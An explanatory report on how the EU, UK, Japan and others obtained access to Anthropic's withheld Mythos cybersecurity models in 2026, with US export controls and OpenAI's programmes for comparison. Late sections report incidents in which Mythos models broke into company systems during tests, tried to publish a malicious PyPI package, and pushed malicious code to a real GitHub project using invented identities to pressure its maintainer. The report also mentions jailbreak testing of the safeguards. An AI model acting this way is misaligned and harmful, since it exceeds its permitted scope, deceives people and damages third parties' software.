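# AI labs as geopolitical actors: government access to withheld AI models and the power it gives their makers

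## Withheld AI models and the kinds of access governments ask for

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Two of the leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are based in San Francisco. Labs usually sell a new model to anyone who will pay for it. In April 2026, however, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to put on general sale, and gave access only to organisations it chose. A model restricted in this way is called a withheld model. Governments that wanted to examine Mythos, or use it on their own networks, had to ask Anthropic for access.

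According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic offered access to Mythos in late May to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but talks over the type and scope of that access continued into September. On 10 September the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. It is puzzling that a bloc of 27 countries, which can fine the makers of general-purpose AI models under its AI Act, spent a summer seeking one company's permission to test a product. The explanation starts with how such products reach their users.

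### Weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run, copy and modify the model, and its maker cannot recall it. Some makers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One example is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

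Anthropic keeps its weights and sells hosted access. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that belong to Anthropic or a cloud company. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the chosen users of Mythos Preview reached it through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hosting gives Anthropic a good deal of control. It stores all traffic on models of this class for 30 days by default to look for misuse, so it can see what a customer has been working on. It can also pass a request to a weaker model. Because its computing capacity is limited, serving one user can leave less for another. In late April the White House opposed a plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 120. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*,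 was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without degrading federal agencies' existing access.

The host can also cut off access to a model, and a government can force it to. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, which administers many of America's export controls, sent Anthropic a letter, the export control directive, telling it to suspend all access to its two newest models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer because sorting foreigners from Americans would have been difficult, RUSI reports. The directive came from the labs' home government, meaning the government whose law binds a lab where it is based. It would not have shut off a copy of the weights already running on a server in Frankfurt. A dependent state, one that has no frontier lab and relies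 on models made abroad, can therefore lose access through a decision by either the company or the company's government, at least while it uses hosted models.

### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Anthropic built Mythos as a general-purpose model, not as a hacking tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model is good at cybersecurity because it is good at writing and understanding code, and a model that can modify complex software can also find security flaws in it. This makes the dangerous skill hard to remove without damaging the useful one, so Anthropic left the model as it was and controlled what reaches the user.

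On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which are the filters, refusals and monitoring that keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that resemble attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this affects under 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters, most importantly the ones on cybersecurity.

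Except during the weeks of the suspension, a government could have bought Fable like any other customer. It would have had nearly the full model for drafting, translation or research, but Opus 4.8 for the work that most interests a cybersecurity agency. The later releases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as one model, with the Mythos version open only to vetted organisations.

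Anthropic first chose who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. The aim was to let the maintainers of important software find and fix its flaws before other labs, or attackers, had comparable models. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself, all of them American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to "over 40 additional organizations", which brought the total to a little over 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the figure as "roughly 50 initial partners". Press reports vary between about 40 and about 50, apparently because some count only part of the group. Fortune (2026) distinguished the named partners from the additional organisations, but some later reports did not.

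Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing's members, who would then pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it returned (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). On 2 June it extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it began moving members into a larger Cyber Verification Program, where security teams can apply for three tiers of access. Access that began by invitation now works more like licensing, though Anthropic still does the vetting.

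### The public bodies involved

The EU bodies involved have different powers. The European Commission proposes and enforces EU law, and it represented the EU in the talks with Anthropic. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the office can request information from a lab, evaluate a model and apply sanctions. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. ENISA, which is based in Greece, helps EU countries and institutions with cybersecurity but does not regulate AI labs.

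The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a state research body that tests leading models, often before release, by agreement with the labs. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute, and some news reports still use the old name. In July 2026 the government moved it into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Unlike these bodies, the US Commerce Department issues orders that bind American labs directly and can reach their customers abroad.

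### Four requests under one word

Reports on these dealings tend to say that a government wants "access", a word that covers at least four different requests. RUSI classifies access by who is asking: governments, independent evaluators or cybersecurity defenders. Classifying it by what the asker wants to do is more useful for understanding power, since a single agency may want several things at once, and a lab may find one easy to grant and another hard.

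A government may want only information about a model, such as documents, test results or an account of something that went wrong. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar attack by one of its agents. Both labs had briefed the Commission privately before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office asked for more. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the voluntary accounts insufficient and wanted details on security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of how people use the models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was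 still assessing the replies in early December. Such requests take little of a lab's computing power and don't give anyone a dangerous tool, but the government learns only what the lab knows and chooses to write down.

Evaluation access, which lets a public body test a model's capabilities and risks for itself, removes some of that dependence. UK AISI had this access to Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute gave the model hacking puzzles of graded difficulty and then directed it to attack a simulated company network that the institute had built. The tests did not involve the British state's real systems.

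The version a tester gets determines what the test measures. Tests on Mythos measure the model's skill, while tests on Fable measure how well the safeguards hold. UK AISI has tested the safeguards too, and Anthropic reported that in a brief testing window the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the filters. In September neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had received. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* rightly treats this gap as important, because different configurations can produce different results. There is no agreed standard for access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but RUSI points out that it doesn't define the phrase.

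Public agencies also get access for defensive work, using the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. An evaluator might finish in weeks, but these agencies need the model for as long as they have software to protect. American agencies had this access first. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* lists government agencies among the mostly American early users, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was one of those with access. The NSA is an awkward example of defensive access because it protects sensitive US government networks and also spies on foreign ones. Techzine reports that Glasswing's rules allow only defensive use, but searching for a flaw looks much the same whether the user means to fix it or exploit it, so the restriction depends on users following the rules and on whatever monitoring the lab can do.

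Defensive use also exposes the agency's code or systems to the company, because a model on the company's servers can only find flaws in code the agency sends it or systems the agency lets it enter. A test on a mock network does not raise this concern. When Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, the two sides had yet to settle how far the company would be able to see into EU systems through Mythos, according to The Star's *Anthropic offers EU access to AI model Mythos*.

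The last kind of request is for defensive access for a country's banks and utilities, which the government makes on their behalf. Japan did this in May. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the country's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo, and that the Japanese government called on the United States to let them use Mythos. The American side signalled that it would view the idea favourably. Both the banks and the government took the request to an American minister, even though Anthropic ran the access scheme.

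Britain's experience with Mythos shows that access for government testing does not imply access for businesses. UK AISI had tested the model in the spring. According to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, in mid-July the big British banks still had no date for receiving it, and the few banks in the country that did have access were mainly the local arms of American lenders.

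The EU's requests combined evaluation and use from the start. Before officials went to San Francisco in late May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that they planned to learn more about Mythos and to ask for its use. Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, a scheme for defenders. The Commission welcomed the offer as a way to get a clear picture of the risks, which is the purpose of an evaluation. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesman had meanwhile said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Those powers cover the supervision of labs and give a hospital or a power company no right to use a model.

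### Leverage

Any of these requests can be refused, and the outcome then depends on leverage, the ability to obtain concessions because a refusal would hurt the other side more than oneself. A government's threat to shut a lab out of its market is strong if the lab would lose more in sales than the country would lose by doing without the lab's models. The threat may be weak if the country's banks and ministries already depend on those models. Leverage can also come from a third party, as it did for Japan's banks when they turned to the US Treasury.

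Observers disagree about who holds power over withheld AI models. Some say the labs do, since they decide who may use the models. Others say the home government does, since it can overrule a lab by letter. Others point to the regulators of large markets, above all the EU, whose rules a lab must follow to sell there. Still others think lasting leverage comes only with AI sovereignty, the degree to which a state controls the AI it depends on, judged layer by layer: the models, the computing power, the data and the day-to-day operation. On that view, states that want a say will have to build more of these layers themselves.

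## How the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it had not given any EU body access to the model. Eight weeks later, the British government was still the only public authority outside the United States known to have access, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, Financial Times, 2026). The EU's AI Office would soon have to supervise such models, but it had no way to test this one.

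Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital policy, spoke on the record throughout the events that followed, so his statements show what the Commission wanted people to hear. Reporters learned most of what they know about Anthropic's terms and Washington's role from anonymous sources.

### Asking for information, April to mid-May

On 17 April Regnier told reporters in Brussels that the Commission was talking to Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. He based the Commission's case on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic had promised to respect. According to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, he said this obliged the company to assess and reduce the risks of a service whether or not it offered it in Europe.

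This gave the Commission grounds to ask what Anthropic knew about Mythos, but it did not give EU officials access to the models. The code is voluntary, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act against a lab. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, cites an April Politico report that some AI Office officials thought the office was understaffed and too weak within the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

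Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times in April that the company was keen to share Mythos with governments allied to the United States. But at the end of the month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the scheme, and the company did not go ahead.

Europe's finance ministers, by contrast, wanted European banks and companies to have the model so that they could check their own systems for weaknesses, according to *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. After the ministers of the euro countries met on 4 May, their president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said that Europe did not have "the luxury of not trying to establish channels of communication with the US". The Commission was still addressing its demands to Anthropic rather than to Washington. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy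 commissioner, was more guarded. *European Commission in talks with Anthropic on Mythos* (Singh, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that the Commission had met the company and was studying what the model meant for EU policy.

On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told the committee that her office had held some discussions with the company but had not gained access to Mythos. She also said that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Since her staff could not run Mythos, they presumably based this analysis on what Anthropic had published or told them.

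Other speakers at the hearing played down the urgency. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and fix flaws, and that he did not expect a security doomsday. Despina Spanou, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, said the discussion was about a whole class of upcoming models and that Europe should not neglect basic precautions. Both points are reasonable, but they were also convenient for institutions whose meetings had produced no results.

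The next day Regnier stated the Commission's position most firmly. He told a briefing that Anthropic had to be transparent, that it owed the Commission assurances about its services, and that the two sides had already met four or five times. He then said that this was not a question of access, and that the EU had passed laws that allowed it to respond to such risks, meaning the AI Act and its cybersecurity legislation. The remarks appear in *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. By then Spain had asked Brussels for more coordination over Mythos, and the matter might be discussed at the AI Board, which brings together the responsible authorities of the 27 member states.

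Regnier's claim about access on 7 May is hard to take at face value. Sioli had told Parliament a day earlier that the talks had not yielded access, which implies that access was one of their aims. Four days later Regnier himself said that the Commission had been trying to get it for weeks without success, as Schaefer reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). One likely reason for the claim is that it shifted the argument from access, which Anthropic could refuse, to legal compliance, where the Commission had some authority.

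By 11 May OpenAI had offered the EU access to its restricted cybersecurity model. Regnier welcomed OpenAI's engagement and said that the talks with OpenAI and Anthropic were "at different stages".

Schaefer's article gives two explanations for why Anthropic was holding back. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thought the company might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with UK AISI, which had a track record. The other explanation is that Washington objected. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that, if true, this raised a fundamental question about Europe's digital sovereignty, and she demanded access "on equal terms".

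Law's explanation fits a request to evaluate the model, where the quality of the tester matters. It doesn't explain why European banks had to wait, since the American banks in Glasswing weren't included as expert evaluators. Washington's opposition could explain both cases. Both explanations may be true, and Anthropic may have found it easier to turn down an untried office when the White House opposed expanding access anyway.

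### San Francisco and the offer to ENISA

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco for meetings on 28 May. On the same day, Regnier told the press in Brussels that Anthropic had given the EU "extensive information" about the risks of the model. The Commission had by then received much of what it had said on 7 May that it wanted, but people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the officials would also ask Anthropic to make the model available to the EU.

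One of these people said that any final decision would probably need US government approval, and that the EU had no confirmed date for meeting Trump administration officials. Another said that Anthropic was urgently working to widen access in Europe but that the outcome was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said only that the visit was part of the company's continuing work with the EU, allied democracies and international institutions. According to Quartz, CNBC had earlier reported Anthropic's position that it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access.

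If that report was right, Anthropic was treating the White House's wishes as almost binding two weeks before the Commerce Department sent its formal directive. The company had good reason to be careful, because it had fallen out with the federal government after resisting some military uses of its models. Schaefer reports that it had also lost its place in a deal to supply AI for classified American networks.

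Soon after the visit, over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On Monday 1 June Regnier confirmed "several productive meetings" and welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access". ENISA's spokesperson told the Financial Times, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." Anthropic declined to comment.

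Neither official mentioned American approval in the remarks the press reported, so it isn't clear whether the White House had agreed to the offer, had not objected, or had not yet heard about it. Regnier did say the Commission was stepping up its discussions with "like-minded partners, including the United States".

The offer was narrower than the earlier requests. Anthropic chose ENISA, which cannot penalise it, over the AI Office, which would soon be able to. The offer also did not cover the banks that the finance ministers had been pleading for, although Anthropic widened Glasswing a day later.

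### Why the terms were difficult

Regnier's word "potential" was accurate. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández that the priority was now to agree terms and set up a framework to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. A source at ENISA said the access had "not yet been confirmed". Unnamed officials give much the same account in Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU sources*.

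None of these sources explained what secure access would involve. ENISA's staff could not have copied a hosted model, but anyone who stole one of their logins could have used the model for hacking. It would have been normal for Anthropic to ask which staff could use Mythos, from which machines, and who would monitor them. Before ENISA, UK AISI was the only foreign public body known to have satisfied Anthropic on such points, and it had years of practice testing models.

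EU officials also worried about how much of the EU's systems Anthropic would see, a question still unresolved in early June. Tests on a mock network or searches of open-source code, which is already public, would reveal little. But if ENISA had searched the EU institutions' own systems, the model's answers would have listed security flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Anthropic's stored traffic would have included that list, which would have been valuable to any intelligence service that could obtain it, including an American one.

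The limits on what Anthropic could see therefore also determined what kind of access the EU got. Strict limits would push ENISA towards evaluating the models on artificial targets, while looser ones would make defensive work possible but sacrifice some secrecy. The press has not reported the terms the two sides eventually agreed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the limits were.

### The June shutdown and the appeal to Washington

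Less than two weeks into the talks, on 12 June, the export control directive made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Reports conflict on whether ENISA had access before the order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that the order cut off, but also says that Anthropic had still been in talks about giving ENISA access only days earlier. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* says Anthropic gave the agency access at the start of June. However, ENISA's spokesperson said on 1 June that the conditions for access were still unsettled, and in September the Commission announced the access as new. ENISA therefore most probably lost an offer that it had not yet been able to take up.

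Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to the older Mythos Preview kept it after the order, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Dragos and Cisco, both American companies, confirmed that they still had access. Mythos Preview was the version that existed when Anthropic made its offer to ENISA. It is unclear why Anthropic did not give the agency that version after 12 June. It may have judged that this would break the spirit of the directive, or the terms may not have been ready.

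The Commission now had to direct its complaints at the American government instead of Anthropic. On Sunday 14 June Regnier said that measures to deal with the risks of powerful models "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. In May he had told Anthropic what it owed the EU, but he made no specific request of the American government. He added only that the Commission was looking at the consequences for European users. A day later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for quick adoption of measures to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

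Leaders discussed the matter at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, with Amodei present. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them it was in the interest of both sides that their citizens and companies could "safely use the best AI models", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on how companies could deploy the most advanced models through "trusted partners". A diplomat familiar with Macron's thinking said the president planned to push for European access and had discussed options with Amodei.

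The French proposal accepted restrictions on these models but called for Europeans to be on the list of approved users. Washington could agree to this more easily than to a demand for unrestricted sale, but the proposal did not specify who would draw up the list.

Virkkunen went to Washington the following week. *Efter AI-stoppet*, Omni's Swedish summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the EU raised access to Fable and Mythos during her visit. She confirmed this in an interview published on 25 June, saying "I have also addressed that myself with the Trump administration," and added that the Commission had been speaking with Anthropic too. She argued that Europe needed the models because they could detect weaknesses in its IT supply chains, and that it should rely less on single companies and on countries outside Europe. The published accounts of the interview do not give the administration's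 answer.

After the US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Fable 5 went back on general sale, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access through a trusted programme. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard describes foreign institutions' access to Mythos in this period as "in limbo". European companies could again buy Fable 5, the filtered model, in July, but ENISA still had no access to the unfiltered one.

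### The July hearing

The European Parliament's internal market committee met Anthropic on 14 July. It had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Anthropic instead sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the committee, asked Greenberg what the company was doing to ensure that nobody would weaponise its model "for geopolitical gain". She told Politico afterwards that the hearing made it clear that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

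Greenberg acknowledged that the past month had shown how the technology brought "additional geopolitical complexity". He said that Anthropic would continue to work with the US government on a sustainable framework, so that customers and governments around the world would know what to expect. He also welcomed the company's conversations with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. In an account of the hearing, White gave no date for ENISA's access but reported that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. That figure would have given legislators, whose own cybersecurity agency was still waiting for access, as much reason to complain as to feel reassured.

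His answer on the framework was the most informative part for the EU, because it showed that Anthropic was promising Europeans predictability but would settle the rules with Washington first. Dirk Gotink, another Dutch member, concluded that the transatlantic partnership was perhaps "not as solid as we always expected it".

At the same hearing Sioli presented the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI. She said it provided "a blueprint to organize access to the models" and would matter for relations with the labs over choosing trusted users. The Commission, which in May had asked for access to one model, now wanted a standing arrangement and some part in deciding which Europeans counted as trusted. It had no agreement on this, and Greenberg had already told the committee that Anthropic was working out its framework with the US government.

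### Mythos 5 in September

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "our constructive engagement with Anthropic", and Anthropic again declined to comment. The announcement came five months after that of Mythos Preview and more than three months after the offer.

After the offer, the two sides argued over terms until 12 June. From then until the end of the month, the directive would have blocked Mythos 5 whatever they agreed. Once the order was lifted, Anthropic still admitted only approved American users while it worked with the US government on the next step. Bloomberg puts the argument over type and scope first and says that the White House's restrictions "further complicated" it. If that is right, Washington lengthened a delay that would have happened anyway, though nobody involved has said on the record how much of the delay came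 from the argument and how much from the restrictions.

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the access as an examination under the AI Act of a model that carries systemic risk. That is doubtful, because Regnier described cooperation and did not mention any legal demand, and the AI Office, not ENISA, has the power to evaluate models under the Act. But the office had gained that power on 2 August, five weeks before the announcement, so Anthropic may have had it in mind.

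ENISA received a model that was already out of date. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for verified organisations only, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, according to BDM. Regnier confirmed that ENISA would not have it. UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. If so, Anthropic was not singling out the EU, since it also withheld the new version from the foreign tester it had trusted first.

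The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that, according to Regnier, ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The agency could therefore compare Mythos with them.

On 9 September, the day before the announcement, Anthropic disclosed an incident that gave ENISA a practical reason to care about secure access. A mistake in setting up a test had let Mythos 5 reach the open internet, where it tried to place a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. On 23 October Anthropic and UK AISI described another incident, from July. After failing to get protected information out of a simulated network, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer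 into accepting it, but the attack failed.

Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The company had switched off the safeguards used in its general-release models. An agency that tests Mythos with similar settings therefore has to keep the model inside its test network and intruders away from its logins.

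### What ENISA did with the access

ENISA does not appear to have published any results from its tests by early December, even in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity in the Union, which came out in November. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), the assessment describes Mythos as a substantial advance in what AI models can do, but ENISA was still evaluating AI's effect on the threat and had not yet included it in its rating of the EU's threat level, which it left at "substantial". The timing partly explains this, since the rating covers the two years to July 2026 and ENISA only got Mythos 5 after that period had ended.

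The agency may also have findings that it can't publish. If it has found flaws in software that people still use, it would normally tell the software's makers first and wait for a fix. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence that the access has been of little use. But because ENISA has published no findings and neither side will say how Anthropic configured the model, outsiders can't check whether the agency received a version good enough for the work.

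There is no public sign that Anthropic has widened the arrangement either. By December the company had moved on to Mythos 5.2, and neither it nor the Commission has announced that ENISA can use that model.

European ministers have meanwhile begun to ask for more than access to a particular model. The EU's digital ministers met on 1 December, after Amodei had published an essay repeating his call to slow the development of frontier models. Anthropic had also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems on which two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that the EU should speak with one voice and promote an international agreement. His French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the view that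 AI safety was the business of other regions, not Europe.

Hungary had already circulated a paper demanding, more concretely, that frontier labs be required to accept independent evaluators on their premises. Such evaluators could examine models like the ones behind the encryption result, which ENISA could not do with its access to Mythos 5.

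## What other governments received and how OpenAI's terms differed

Before the EU obtained Mythos 5 in September, several other governments had dealt with Anthropic on quite different terms. Britain's testers had Mythos Preview in April, and Japan arranged its access through the US Treasury. OpenAI had offered Europe its cybersecurity model in May.

### Britain's testers and Britain's banks

In April the AI Security Institute published its test results for Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on the institute's simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders and the model was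 not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-protected system.

The institute kept its access as the model improved. In mid-May it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

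British banks fared much worse. On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would have the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks later Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said they were still waiting. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", and he could not explain why the process differed "from one company to another" (Milliken, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026). In mid-July Anthropic told Seers that it had begun to roll out Mythos 5 outside the United States, though not yet to the big British lenders.

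UK AISI had been using Mythos for two months by early June, but some commentators concluded that Washington had shut Britain out. Europinion's opinion piece *Washington Holds the Pen, Mythos Provides the Ink* argued that Britain still had no access at that point, while France, Germany and Italy were beginning to receive the model. It is hard to check whether this comparison holds for banks, because the press reports that list those three countries don't name any recipients there.

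### The June widening

Those reports concerned the expansion of Project Glasswing on 2 June, which brought the number of organisations with access to about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* gives a partial list, obtained from people familiar with the matter, that includes Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and seven EU countries, along with NATO and ENISA, although ENISA had not yet agreed terms. The companies included Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom from South Korea, and the payments network Swift.

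Anthropic said it chose the members because of the damage an attack on each could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, so some may have started well after 2 June.

The White House had opposed a smaller expansion five weeks earlier. The company said it had worked closely with the US government and others before this one, but it did not explain why the government's position had changed. Japan's case suggests that some of the new places resulted from talks between governments.

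Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, on 12 May, the same day he met the three big Japanese banks. He told her that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would have Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Access took three weeks. In a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), Katayama says that the two governments had agreed on the participants "for some time" and had coordinated the timing of the announcement. She considered Bessent's commitment "largely fulfilled". Her account comes closer than any other public account to describing access to a private company's product as a deal between two finance ministries.

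Japan's government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had received access to Mythos, although the country counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*.

In April, Indian officials held separate talks with the US government and with Anthropic at its American headquarters. They wanted equitable access to Mythos so that India's critical infrastructure would not be at a disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* reports that officials raised only national concerns and the protection of infrastructure, and would not plead for individual companies. In Japan, by contrast, the government took up the banks' case.

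In May the Indian government reportedly also asked Anthropic to host its models in India, because it was concerned about data protection and its legal jurisdiction over sensitive information (Business Today, 2026). Local hosting could have eased those concerns, though Anthropic could still have switched the models off. Anthropic's June announcement mentions no such arrangement.

For South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the published accounts name recipients or countries but describe no specific government request. Australia may have gained an indirect source of information. On 25 May the AI Security Institute announced an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, though the announcement does not mention Mythos.

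### OpenAI's vetted programmes

OpenAI handled the same problem by letting defenders apply for access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, checks the identity of individuals and companies and then gives them models that refuse fewer security tasks. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not mention Anthropic, but most readers probably noticed the comparison.

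The difference was smaller than some coverage suggested. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, was for the highest tiers only, starting with a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The Next Web described OpenAI as having scaled the model to thousands of vetted defenders, but that number was the target for the whole programme. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 companies, all American, as Glasswing's launch partners had been. OpenAI also gave the model to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for evaluation.

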